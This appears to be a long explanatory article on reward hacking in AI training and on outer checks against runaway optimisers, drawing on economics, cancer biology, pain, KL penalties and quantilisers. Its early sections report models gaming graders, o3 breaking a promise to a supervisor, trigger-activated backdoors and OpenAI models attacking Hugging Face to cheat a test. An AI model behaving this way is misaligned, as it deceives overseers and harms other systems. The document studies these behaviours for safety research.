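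where *R* is the share of programs written in style A. A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, one that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the code work better. In other pairs of copies, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law took the place of users or the grader.

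To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

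They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This run trained the model only for capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and the law. Its choices between the other three changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

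The clearest result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then faced a task that required it. One copy had read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
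|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by 68 at the late one. The late model had broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in most cases, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar difference.

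Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so a collection of tricks cannot easily explain the increase. Kimi's gap may be smaller partly because the documents were about OpenAI, which did not make Kimi.

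The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably. If they found no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not be sure whether the model was free of it or the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. In both of the 2026 hacking experiments, the models behaved well when no reward was apparent. When a reward was apparent, only MacDiarmid and colleagues found severe and consistent misbehaviour that extended well beyond hacking.

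Part of the reason may be that their documents about hacks described many different tricks as "reward hacking". This could have led the model to group the tricks into one trait and associate that trait with the dishonest characters in its training text. Such documents do not seem to be enough on their own, though. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute also gave openly available models information about hacks before training, and these models reliably learned to hack but misbehaved in other ways only inconsistently.

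The choice of model could also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 became broadly misaligned when researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning may affect them differently because it reinforces what a model already does, and so builds on the model's existing character. Another suggestion is that recent models have been trained on a lot of text about coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so a model that learns to hack might now resemble one of those assistants instead of a villain.

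The strength of the training more likely explains the difference between the two 2026 experiments. Anthropic used large-scale reinforcement learning on a very capable model. The team that trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 acknowledged that its training might have been too short or too weak to produce a consistent drive for reward. Almost all of that team's environments involved software, which may have kept the hacking narrow.

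Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a particular range of tasks, and their findings suggest how the results could fit together. A model could pursue the grader in short programming exercises and hardly reason about one in other tasks. That range might widen with more training on more kinds of task. No experiment has yet tested this by changing one factor at a time while keeping the model, the documents and the amount of training the same.

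### Whether reward becomes what the model wants

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. Reward strengthens whatever produced the successful behaviour, whether or not that involved thinking about reward. Højmark and colleagues cite him for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of it.

The goblin case supports Turner's account, because OpenAI's reward made creatures more common in the model's writing and they stayed common where that reward did not apply. The CoinRun agent also supports it, since it learned to run right and ignored the coin that had earned all its rewards. The tricks that gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned fit the account too, at least in tasks where the models made no effort to find out how to score.

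The late version of o3 is harder to explain this way. If training had only strengthened a habit of finishing tasks, a change in the model's beliefs about the grader should not have made it abandon unfinished tasks so often. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5. When researchers adjusted the model's internal values to counteract that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so it had been using the representation to score well.

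This need not contradict Turner's account of how reward works. Across a varied set of tasks, working out what the grader checks helps a model score well, so training strengthens that behaviour along with everything else that leads to high scores. A model may then acquire the aim of satisfying graders, much as the CoinRun agent acquired the aim of going right. Turner is right that reward does not automatically become the goal, but his argument does not rule out that a particular model will learn to pursue reward.

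The experiments also leave open why such a model seeks the grader's approval. Approval might be its final goal, or a way to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between these. Anthropic's model, trained on 80 hackable environments, seemed to pursue only the reward for its current task. That is less alarming than a long-term plan, but it was enough to lead the model to attack other systems.

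An aim of satisfying the grader is harder for trainers to correct than an aim of running to the right. They could correct the CoinRun agent by moving the coin, because the agent then lost reward by running to the wall. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward loses no reward in any training task, so adding more varied tasks does not expose its aim. If the grader makes a mistake, this model scores higher than one that does what people intended. Trainers can improve the grader, but changing what it rewards does not penalise the aim of satisfying it.

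### Permission to take the shortcut

One response is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may take shortcuts, and remove this permission afterwards. A model that hacks a task during training is then following its instructions, so the reward does not teach it to disobey. A shortcut that the grader accepts will earn a reward with or without permission, but permission may keep the model from also learning something worse.

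Dubiński and colleagues report that, in experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, adding a sentence that gave the model permission to hack reduced broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use this method in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it works by breaking an association between hacking and bad character that the model learned from its training text. This would explain why a single sentence can have such a large effect.

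Dubiński and colleagues found that when models are trained on bad behaviour with an instruction that excuses it, the behaviour can return if a later prompt resembles that instruction. In one experiment, the training answers suggested that the speaker was Adolf Hitler, and an instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without such an instruction, most of these models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler, whereas models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Some models gave the name even when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

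The models had learned to behave well in ordinary conversations and badly in those that resembled their training. A simpler experiment shows how easily this happens. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and the poisonous ones were all for fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Someone who did not know that the poisonous recipes were for fish would have had little reason to try that question.

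The gap may be smaller in Anthropic's training because its models learn from their own attempts and reason in writing before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for such answers. They then asked the models unrelated questions with the same instruction in place.

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
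|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | From another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From a model that reasoned, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From a model that reasoned, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also stopped similar or opposite instructions from leading to misaligned answers, but the same change made little difference to Qwen3-32B. These experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so they do not measure how large the gap is in Claude. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that the method works less well for behaviour that a model already strongly associates with bad character. This limit may apply less to hacking a test, which is a milder offence than imitating Hitler.

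Inoculation prompting tries to influence what the model learns. It is not an outer constraint, because it cannot stop the model if that influence fails. It also leaves the grader's mistakes in place, so the model can keep exploiting them even if it does nothing worse. During training, developers therefore still need to block the shortcuts they can find.

### How often current models hack

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives figures for individual models:

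| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and that openly available models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from 25 scenarios. One hack in 25 attempts would already be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once, but 25 is still a small sample of the tasks that people give these models. Gray Swan also carries out private evaluations for AI companies, although it funds the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

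The large differences between models show that high rates are not inevitable, but a low rate in one test may not carry over to another. Rogero cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one coding benchmark. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Neither figure is comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of hacking differ.

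Asking a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 METR experiment, a model hacked 80% of the time with the original instructions. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the designer intended raised it to 95%. These figures may not hold for newer models, but they show that a model can understand a prohibition and still ignore it.

It is also unclear whether hacking will decline as models improve. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's. The same was true on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's models, but on SpecBench more capable models hacked less. Better models need fewer shortcuts because they can solve more problems honestly, but they can also find shortcuts that weaker models would miss.

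The shortcuts have become more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on a test. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months during training, and that the company did not notice until the system crashed. Training would have rewarded these successes like any others. The Anthropic team whose model learned from 80 hackable environments tentatively concluded that hacking during training may have contributed to incidents of this kind. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, its model made unauthorised attacks only after it had learned to hack.

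## Slow selection by real results as a check on fast inner optimisers

An automatic grader can approve a program in seconds, but a model trained against it may learn to pass the tests without writing code that works. For example, it might write an accounting program that only stores the answers to the ten tests. Customers take months to judge the program, but they will find that it can't do their accounts. If enough of them stop paying, the company that sold it will close, even though the program passed its tests.

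In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that many systems combine these two kinds of feedback. A fast inner process learns and plans using measures that may be badly wrong. A slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or death, depends on real results and eventually removes inner processes that go too far wrong. The outer process is very wasteful, but it is hard to distort because it does not rely on anyone's report.

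### One verdict on millions of decisions

Suppose a business owner only ever learns whether her business has gone bankrupt. Over the years she makes millions of decisions about premises, staff and advertising, but she gets only one bit of information about all of them. If the business fails, the cause could be a careless accountant, the wrong city or a new regulation. Branwen sees no general way to learn from such outcomes except to compare many companies and see which habits are more common among the survivors.

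Some machine-learning methods work in much the same way. They try many slightly different networks and favour those with the best scores, without identifying which actions helped. Other methods learn more from each result. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, trained a network to play the video game Pong in batches of 100 games, each with about 200 decisions. If the network wins 12 games, training makes all 2,400 decisions in those games more likely and all 17,600 decisions in the lost games less likely, including the good ones. Good moves occur slightly more often in games the network wins, so after roughly 200,000 games it played a little better than its computer opponent. Branwen reports that more refined versions of this method need a tenth to a third as many games as evolutionary methods.

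A program that learns a model of its surroundings can do even better, because it can use the model to trace a result back to the actions that caused it. One such program, PILCO, learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, while methods like Karpathy's can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation for much harder tasks, and mistakes in a learned model carry over to the plans based on it.

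An invented example shows what an owner gains and loses by using faster feedback. A baker wants to know how many grams of salt per batch her customers like best. Each year she asks 100 members of staff and suppliers, whose estimates are on average 2 grams too high. Her accounts give one estimate a year, which is right on average. Each estimate from either source also has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 grams. After *n* years, the typical error is √(4 + 1/*n*) grams for the average of the opinions and 10/√*n* grams for the average of the estimates from the accounts.

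| Years | Typical error of the opinions | Typical error of the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The opinions are the better guide for about 25 years. But if they were 20 grams too high, they would be worse than the accounts from the first year, and asking more people with the same taste would not help. The baker does best to follow the opinions and check them against the accounts. A slow check can catch large errors long before it can correct small ones. After four years, the accounts are accurate enough for the baker to detect a bias of 20 grams but not one of 2 grams.

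### Firms and bankruptcy

The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. A delivery company could hold an auction among its drivers every morning, but it tells them where to go. Coase's answer, as Branwen summarises it, is that bargaining costs money, partners may betray each other and trade secrets can leak. Firms therefore plan internally, and their departments pursue targets such as deliveries per hour, with bankruptcy as the outside check on those targets.

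As computers improve, companies can plan on a larger scale, and some people have proposed planning a whole economy this way. Branwen quotes Cosma Shalizi, who thinks planning works inside firms because making money gives them a clear and narrow objective. Shalizi expects the calculations for a whole economy to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, and he says nobody knows how to settle what the plan should aim for.

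Bankruptcy also has an advantage over bonuses because it depends on everything a firm does. A bonus for punctuality led Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder to neglect detail, which his client could not measure. Customers who dislike the result can still put him out of business. Branwen similarly argues for paying chief executives according to the share price, since no short list of measures covers their work. He accepts that this will sometimes reward them for events they had nothing to do with.

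Selection nevertheless improves firms much less than it improves animals. Branwen argues that this is because firms can't copy themselves reliably, although they do vary and some fail. A company that sets up a new division may not reproduce whatever made the old one successful.

To see how much copying matters, suppose half the bakeries in a town judge their own performance by a sound measure and half by a misleading one. Each year 5% of the first group and 20% of the second would fail. A new bakery replaces each one that closes. The invented figures below give the share of bakeries that use the sound measure under three arrangements:

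| Years | New bakeries copy survivors | New bakeries choose at random | New bakeries copy survivors, but the state rescues three-quarters of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| 10 | 85% | 72% | 60% |
| 20 | 97% | 78% | 68% |

The share rises in every column even though nobody in the town knows which measure is sound. This rise requires many closures, about 99 in the first ten years for a town of 100 bakeries with copying and no rescues. If new owners choose their measure at random, the share can never rise above 80%, because they keep bringing the misleading measure back. If bakeries failed for reasons unrelated to their measures, the share would stay at 50%.

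The bakeries in the last column behave the same whether or not the state will rescue them, but real managers may take more risks if they expect help, even before the firm receives any money. János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of a firm that expects someone to cover its losses. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the idea to socialist, transitional and market economies.

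Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000), in *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*, asked managers at 249 recently privatised Mongolian firms what would happen if a sudden fall in revenue threatened jobs. About 27% expected the government to make up at least some of the loss. The figure was 19% among firms with no state ownership and 47% among those partly owned by the central government. The link with central ownership remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that the state had kept shares in firms it was likely to rescue anyway. The survey shows which managers expected a rescue, but not whether they ran their firms less carefully as a result.

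A change in German banking provides a better test. Until 2001, the state guaranteed the debts of local savings banks, so the banks' creditors had little reason to worry about a failure. After a legal dispute, the European Union ordered an end to the guarantees, with a transition period until 2005. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) compared the banks' lending before and after the decision.

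Gropp and colleagues found that the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. The average borrower's Z-score, where higher means safer, rose by 7.5%, and the average loan shrank by 17.2%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest even though they were safer. The effect was larger at banks that had benefited more from the guarantee and did not appear in a control group of banks that had never had one. The researchers conclude that the guarantees had encouraged risky lending.

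Körner and Schnabel (2013) reached the opposite conclusion about the same banks in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*. They found that the savings banks took more risks after the guarantees ended. They argue that the larger regional state banks connected with the savings banks had to pay more to borrow and passed on some of the cost. This made the savings banks less valuable, so they had less to lose by gambling. In their view, lenders did not start to watch the savings banks more closely. Hakenes and Schnabel (2006), in *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking*, had earlier reported that guarantees led the competitors of protected banks, but not the protected banks themselves, to take more risks.

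A guarantee can weaken the fear of failure, but it can also give a bank more profits to protect, and the evidence does not settle which effect is stronger. Bankruptcy removes bad firms whether or not their managers respond to the threat, but it improves behaviour in advance only if managers fear it and have something to lose.

### Cells that divide too much

Cells in an animal's body vary, and a cell that divides more than its neighbours leaves more descendants. This fast selection inside a single body favours growth, even though cells do not plan or have an objective in the sense that a chess program does. The slower selection among whole animals favours bodies that keep growth under control.

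Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, identify five kinds of cooperation that a complex body needs from its cells. Cancer involves a breakdown in them:

| What cells normally do | What happens in cancer |
|---|---|
| Limit their division | They divide without control |
| Die when the body no longer needs them | They survive |
| Specialise in different jobs | They lose their specialised form |
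| Share food and oxygen | They draw blood vessels towards themselves |
| Maintain the tissue around them | They break it down and spread |

Aktipis and colleagues call this "cheating", meaning that a cell breaks a shared rule and gains an advantage, not that it follows a strategy.

The body has several overlapping controls on cell division, including mechanisms that make a cell die or permanently stop dividing when it starts to multiply. These controls fail in one cancer of clams and related shellfish, in which the diseased blood cells make too much of a protein that traps and disables p53, a protein that normally suppresses tumours. The disease usually peaks in autumn, when it affects up to 95% of the animals in some populations of softshell clams.

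Larger bodies have more cells that could escape control, but elephants and whales get less cancer than their number of cells would suggest. Aktipis and colleagues expect larger and more complex organisms to have evolved more ways of suppressing cancer, which would explain the difference. If so, the outer constraint grew stronger as the inner process became more dangerous.

Genes can also spread while harming the animal that carries them. A parent normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring, but some selfish genes reach more than half, for instance by disabling sperm that do not carry them. Suppose a male with one copy of such a gene passes it to 90% of his offspring, but the gene reduces his number of offspring from 100 to 80. It reaches 72 of them, compared with 50 for an ordinary gene in a male with 100 offspring, so it spreads while it is rare. In house mice,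 a group of genes called the t haplotype has a similar advantage in males.

Most of the animal's other genes reach fewer offspring under this arrangement. A gene on another chromosome would reach 40 of the 80 offspring, but if it could block the selfish gene and restore normal fertility, it would reach 50 of 100. Selection therefore favours genes that suppress selfish ones. Biologists have sometimes discovered a suppressed selfish gene by crossing fruit flies from different populations. Some of the descendants inherit the selfish gene without its suppressor, and the affected males father mostly daughters.

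### Pain and its absence

Branwen treats pain as a check on the planning brain. People may plan many years ahead, and any of the estimates behind their plans may be wrong. Pain gives them immediate feedback about damage to their skin, muscles and joints. They can act in spite of it if they have a good enough reason, as they do when they get vaccinated, but they can't simply dismiss it.

Branwen accepts that a mind capable of flawless planning might not need painful pain, but people cannot plan flawlessly. Branwen quotes Morsella, who imagined a nervous system in which running across burning sand to reach water would feel good because it was the right thing to do. If the sand were hotter than expected, or the water were not there, the runner would still feel good for as long as the plan seemed right, and could be crippled before discovering the mistake.

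The unpleasantness of pain seems to be essential. Some patients given morphine after pain has begun say the pain is as intense as before but they no longer mind it. People with pain asymbolia also feel pain without being troubled by it, and Branwen notes that they can maim or kill themselves.

Some people are born unable to feel pain. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* collects data on 181 people with one inherited form of the condition. Of these, 64% had broken bones or deformed joints, and 75% had injured themselves. But this form also left nearly all of them unable to sweat, 89% had repeated fevers, and 75% had an intellectual disability, so the injury figures do not isolate the effect of feeling no pain.

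Deaths are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites older estimates that almost 20% of children with this form died before age three, but fever can kill these children too. Survival has since improved, partly because doctors diagnose the condition earlier and adults watch the children closely. This supervision is an outer constraint that replaces some of the protection pain would have given.

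A boy in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* provides clearer evidence. He had a form of the condition without these complications and was developing normally at 18 months. At 15 months, hot liquid had burned his face, neck and body, apparently without causing pain. He later bit himself, knocked his head and had several painless skull fractures. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many patients' wounds to curiosity, and describes a nine-year-old girl whose elbow had been deformed but painless for five years. Even a minor injury can become serious because the child keeps using the damaged joint.

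Leprosy damages the nerves, so people who once felt pain stop feeling it. Without that warning, patients injure themselves and the wounds become infected. According to the International Leprosy Association, the hand surgeon Paul Brand pioneered the idea that patients lost fingers and toes because of these injuries and infections, not because the disease made their flesh decay.

Brand spent years trying to develop an artificial replacement for pain. Branwen retells the story from Brand and Yancey's *The gift nobody wants* (1993). Computerised gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned patients of danger. Patients ignored the warnings, because stopping was inconvenient and the damage would come later. A version with electric shocks was harder to ignore, so patients switched it off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on.

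These patients evidently saw some value in the device, since they switched it back on. They disabled it only when it interfered with something they wanted to do, which was exactly when they needed it. Branwen gives no figures for how many patients did this, but the story shows a weakness in any check that the person or system under it can turn off. Such a check may seem to work for months if it never conflicts with an important plan.

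### How well the cases support the argument

The evidence from cells and pain is fairly strong because biologists can trace how losing a control leads to the damage. In the clams, they have identified the protein that disables the tumour suppressor. The fruit-fly crosses come close to an experiment because breeding separates a selfish gene from its suppressor, and the distorted sex ratio then appears.

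The evidence from economics is weaker. Branwen gives the Soviet Union as an example of an economy without an outer check. The Soviet Union did lack ordinary bankruptcy, but it was also a dictatorship with a very different history from most market economies, so its economic failures can't all be due to one missing check. The German reform is more informative, although it restored a check instead of removing one and researchers disagree about its effects.

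Branwen's argument also covers two different kinds of constraint. Bankruptcy is selection by real results, whereas pain and the controls on cell division are limits that natural selection produced and that act during an animal's life. Pain is itself a proxy for injury, and chronic pain persists without serving any useful purpose. The cases of Brand's patients therefore support the claim that a system should not control its own check, but they do not show that the check has to be slow or wait for a real disaster.

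Branwen describes the outer measure as the "ground truth", but it measures only its own criterion, which may not be what people want. *Principles of cooperation* (2015) gives an example from cancer, where the body suppresses cheating cells just strongly enough, and for just long enough, to function until reproductive age. A person of seventy would prefer better protection, but natural selection has only weakly favoured it.

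Markets select for solvency, which also differs from the public good. A company can survive because it has a monopoly or regulators protect it, even though some of its customers might be better off if it failed. The German savings banks had a legal duty to give local people and firms easy access to credit. When they refused their riskiest borrowers, they may have become safer while serving that purpose less well. Like a badly chosen reward, the outer process in these cases can reliably select for something other than the intended goal.

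The designers of an artificial system can choose its outer measure, which nobody could do for natural selection. Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, selected their capture-the-flag agents by victories while each agent learned from game points. They wanted agents that won, so victory was an unusually good outer measure. Such a measure is much harder to find for a system that gives medical advice or runs a company.

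### Too few trials, or only one

Selection by results also needs enough results. Branwen compares farming with traditional medicine. A farmer sees a harvest every year, bad methods can ruin him, and the harvest often depends fairly directly on the method. A healer sees patients who would have recovered anyway, and a useless herb rarely destroys a whole society. Branwen argues that selection among societies has therefore done little to remove bad remedies, even over many centuries. Customs also change as people pass them on, so a society can lose a useful discovery.

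Rare failures are especially hard to learn from. Suppose a practice gives a firm a 1% chance of ruin each year. A firm that uses it has an 82% chance of surviving for 20 years, so surviving that long is poor evidence that the practice is safe. If 1,000 independent firms use it, about ten fail in the first year, and the other 990 can easily detect the risk from those failures.

The failures must also be independent. If all 1,000 firms rely on one computer system whose failure would ruin them all, they amount to one trial. Their combined record will probably show no failures until the year they all fail. Identical copies of a trained network could have this problem too, because they share weights and therefore many weaknesses. Branwen expects companies to evolve faster as software replaces more of their staff, because software can be copied exactly. Exact copying would preserve improvements,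 but it would also spread any hidden fault to every copy, so it is important to keep some variety.

A population that learns and evolves can still die out, as the successful population that Ackley and Littman studied in depth in their simulation eventually did. Unlike a simulation, a real population cannot be restarted after it dies out.

The main limit on Branwen's backstop is that selection acts only after something has failed, although the threat of ruin may make managers careful and failures elsewhere may warn them. If one mistake destroyed every firm, or everyone who might correct it, there would be no survivors to copy. At a 1% risk each year, the chance of at least one such failure within a century is about 63%, and there would be no earlier failures of this kind to learn from. Protection has to work before the first one, as pain does when it makes someone drop a hot pan before the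 burn becomes deep.

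## Limits on how hard and how far an inner optimiser may push

Designers can also limit an optimiser before anything fails, by restricting how far training changes a model, how selectively a system chooses between options, or what the system can reach while it works. Each limit depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Staying close to a trusted model

A reward model usually learns from answers from an earlier version of the language model, so it is most reliable on similar answers. The KL penalty is meant to keep the model giving such answers. It reduces the reward by *β* times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the answers *y* that the model in training, *π*, gives, where *π*₀ is the reference model. The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times as likely the answer has become.

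*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the exact formula for the best model under the penalty, which produces each answer *y* with a probability proportional to *π*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*), where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward. An extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when *β* = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when *β* = 0.1.

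As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, the penalty limits how much a model changes, but not in which direction. It guarantees that hacking stays rare only if the reference model rarely hacked and the KL divergence is small. Suppose the reference model hacks once in 1,000 answers. The highest rate of hacking that each KL divergence allows is then:

| KL divergence | Highest possible rate of hacking |
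|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 6.9 or more | 100% |

A model could move just as far without hacking at all, so these are upper limits and not predictions, but they rise quickly.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, since a few people are thousands of times richer than average, whereas nobody is even twice the average height.

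With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by giving answers with enormous scores slightly more often. Suppose it raises the chance of a reward above *t* to 1/*t*. Those answers then contribute at least one point to the average reward, whatever *t* is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original chance of exceeding *t* was 1/*t*³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it was e^(−*t*), which is not.

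| Threshold (*t*) | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty for gaining the same point of reward falls almost to zero as *t* rises. The model's other answers hardly change, so if the enormous scores are mistakes, the model is no more useful than it was before training. But if the errors and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

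The negative result shows that such models exist, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase the reward and the KL divergence together. They also used two openly available reward models to score tens of thousands of pieces of text. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a model could exploit without a large KL divergence. If a model gave the best text from that search in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026.

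A proxy can still be unsafe when its errors have light tails. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the quality of the answers. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, so the highest proxy scores go to overrated mediocre answers.

A reward with a maximum, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it, cannot have a heavy tail. However, capping a reward can create a bad proxy. If a trading program gets the same reward for every loss above £1,000, the reward does not discourage a £2 million loss any more than a £2,000 loss.

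### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit whose guarantee does not depend on the shape of the errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her "quantilizers" with the example of a program that tries to win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser works as follows:

1. It starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as the trading plans that human traders come up with.
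2. It ranks the options by the proxy.
3. It chooses at random from the best fraction *f*.

Every option in the best fraction *f* becomes 1/*f* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, and the others are never chosen. Let *c* be the average amount by which the proxy overrates an option in the trusted distribution, with underrated options counting as zero. Even if all the overrated options are in the best fraction, the proxy overrates the chosen option by at most *c*/*f* on average. With *c* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, this limit is 0.1.

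Suppose one in 10,000 of the traders' plans would cause a crash costing £10 million, which the proxy ignores. The average hidden cost is £1,000 per plan, or 0.001 in millions of pounds. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, narrowing the choice has these effects:

| Plans to choose from | Average proxy score (standard deviations above the mean) | Highest expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
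| All | 0 | £1,000 |
| Best 10% | 1.8 | £10,000 |
| Best 1% | 2.7 | £100,000 |
| Best 0.1% | 3.4 | £1 million |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible harm by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. A program that always chose the top-ranked plan would cause a crash every time if that plan led to one.

A KL penalty does not cap how much more likely an individual option can become. In the last row of the heavy-tailed example, the model made the extreme answers a million times as likely with a KL divergence of 0.013, whereas a quantiliser with *f* = 0.01 cannot make any option more than 100 times as likely.

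The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If ordinary plans occasionally lead to disasters so large that nobody can estimate the plans' average harm, *c* is unknown and the limit can't be calculated. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. A program that quantilised ten decisions in a row at *f* = 0.01 could make a particular sequence 100¹⁰ times as likely, so it needs to quantilise whole plans. Finally, a quantiliser can choose only plans that people would sometimes have produced themselves.

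### Measuring the distance

Small changes in a system's actions can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller that gives slightly less insulin than the original at each step lets the patient's blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore recommends limiting changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurs.

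One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned. In one simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and average speed is a good proxy for short journeys. Optimising it led the cars to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but meant that the drivers waiting to join never reached their destinations.

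With *r* for the correlation and each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)) / *r*

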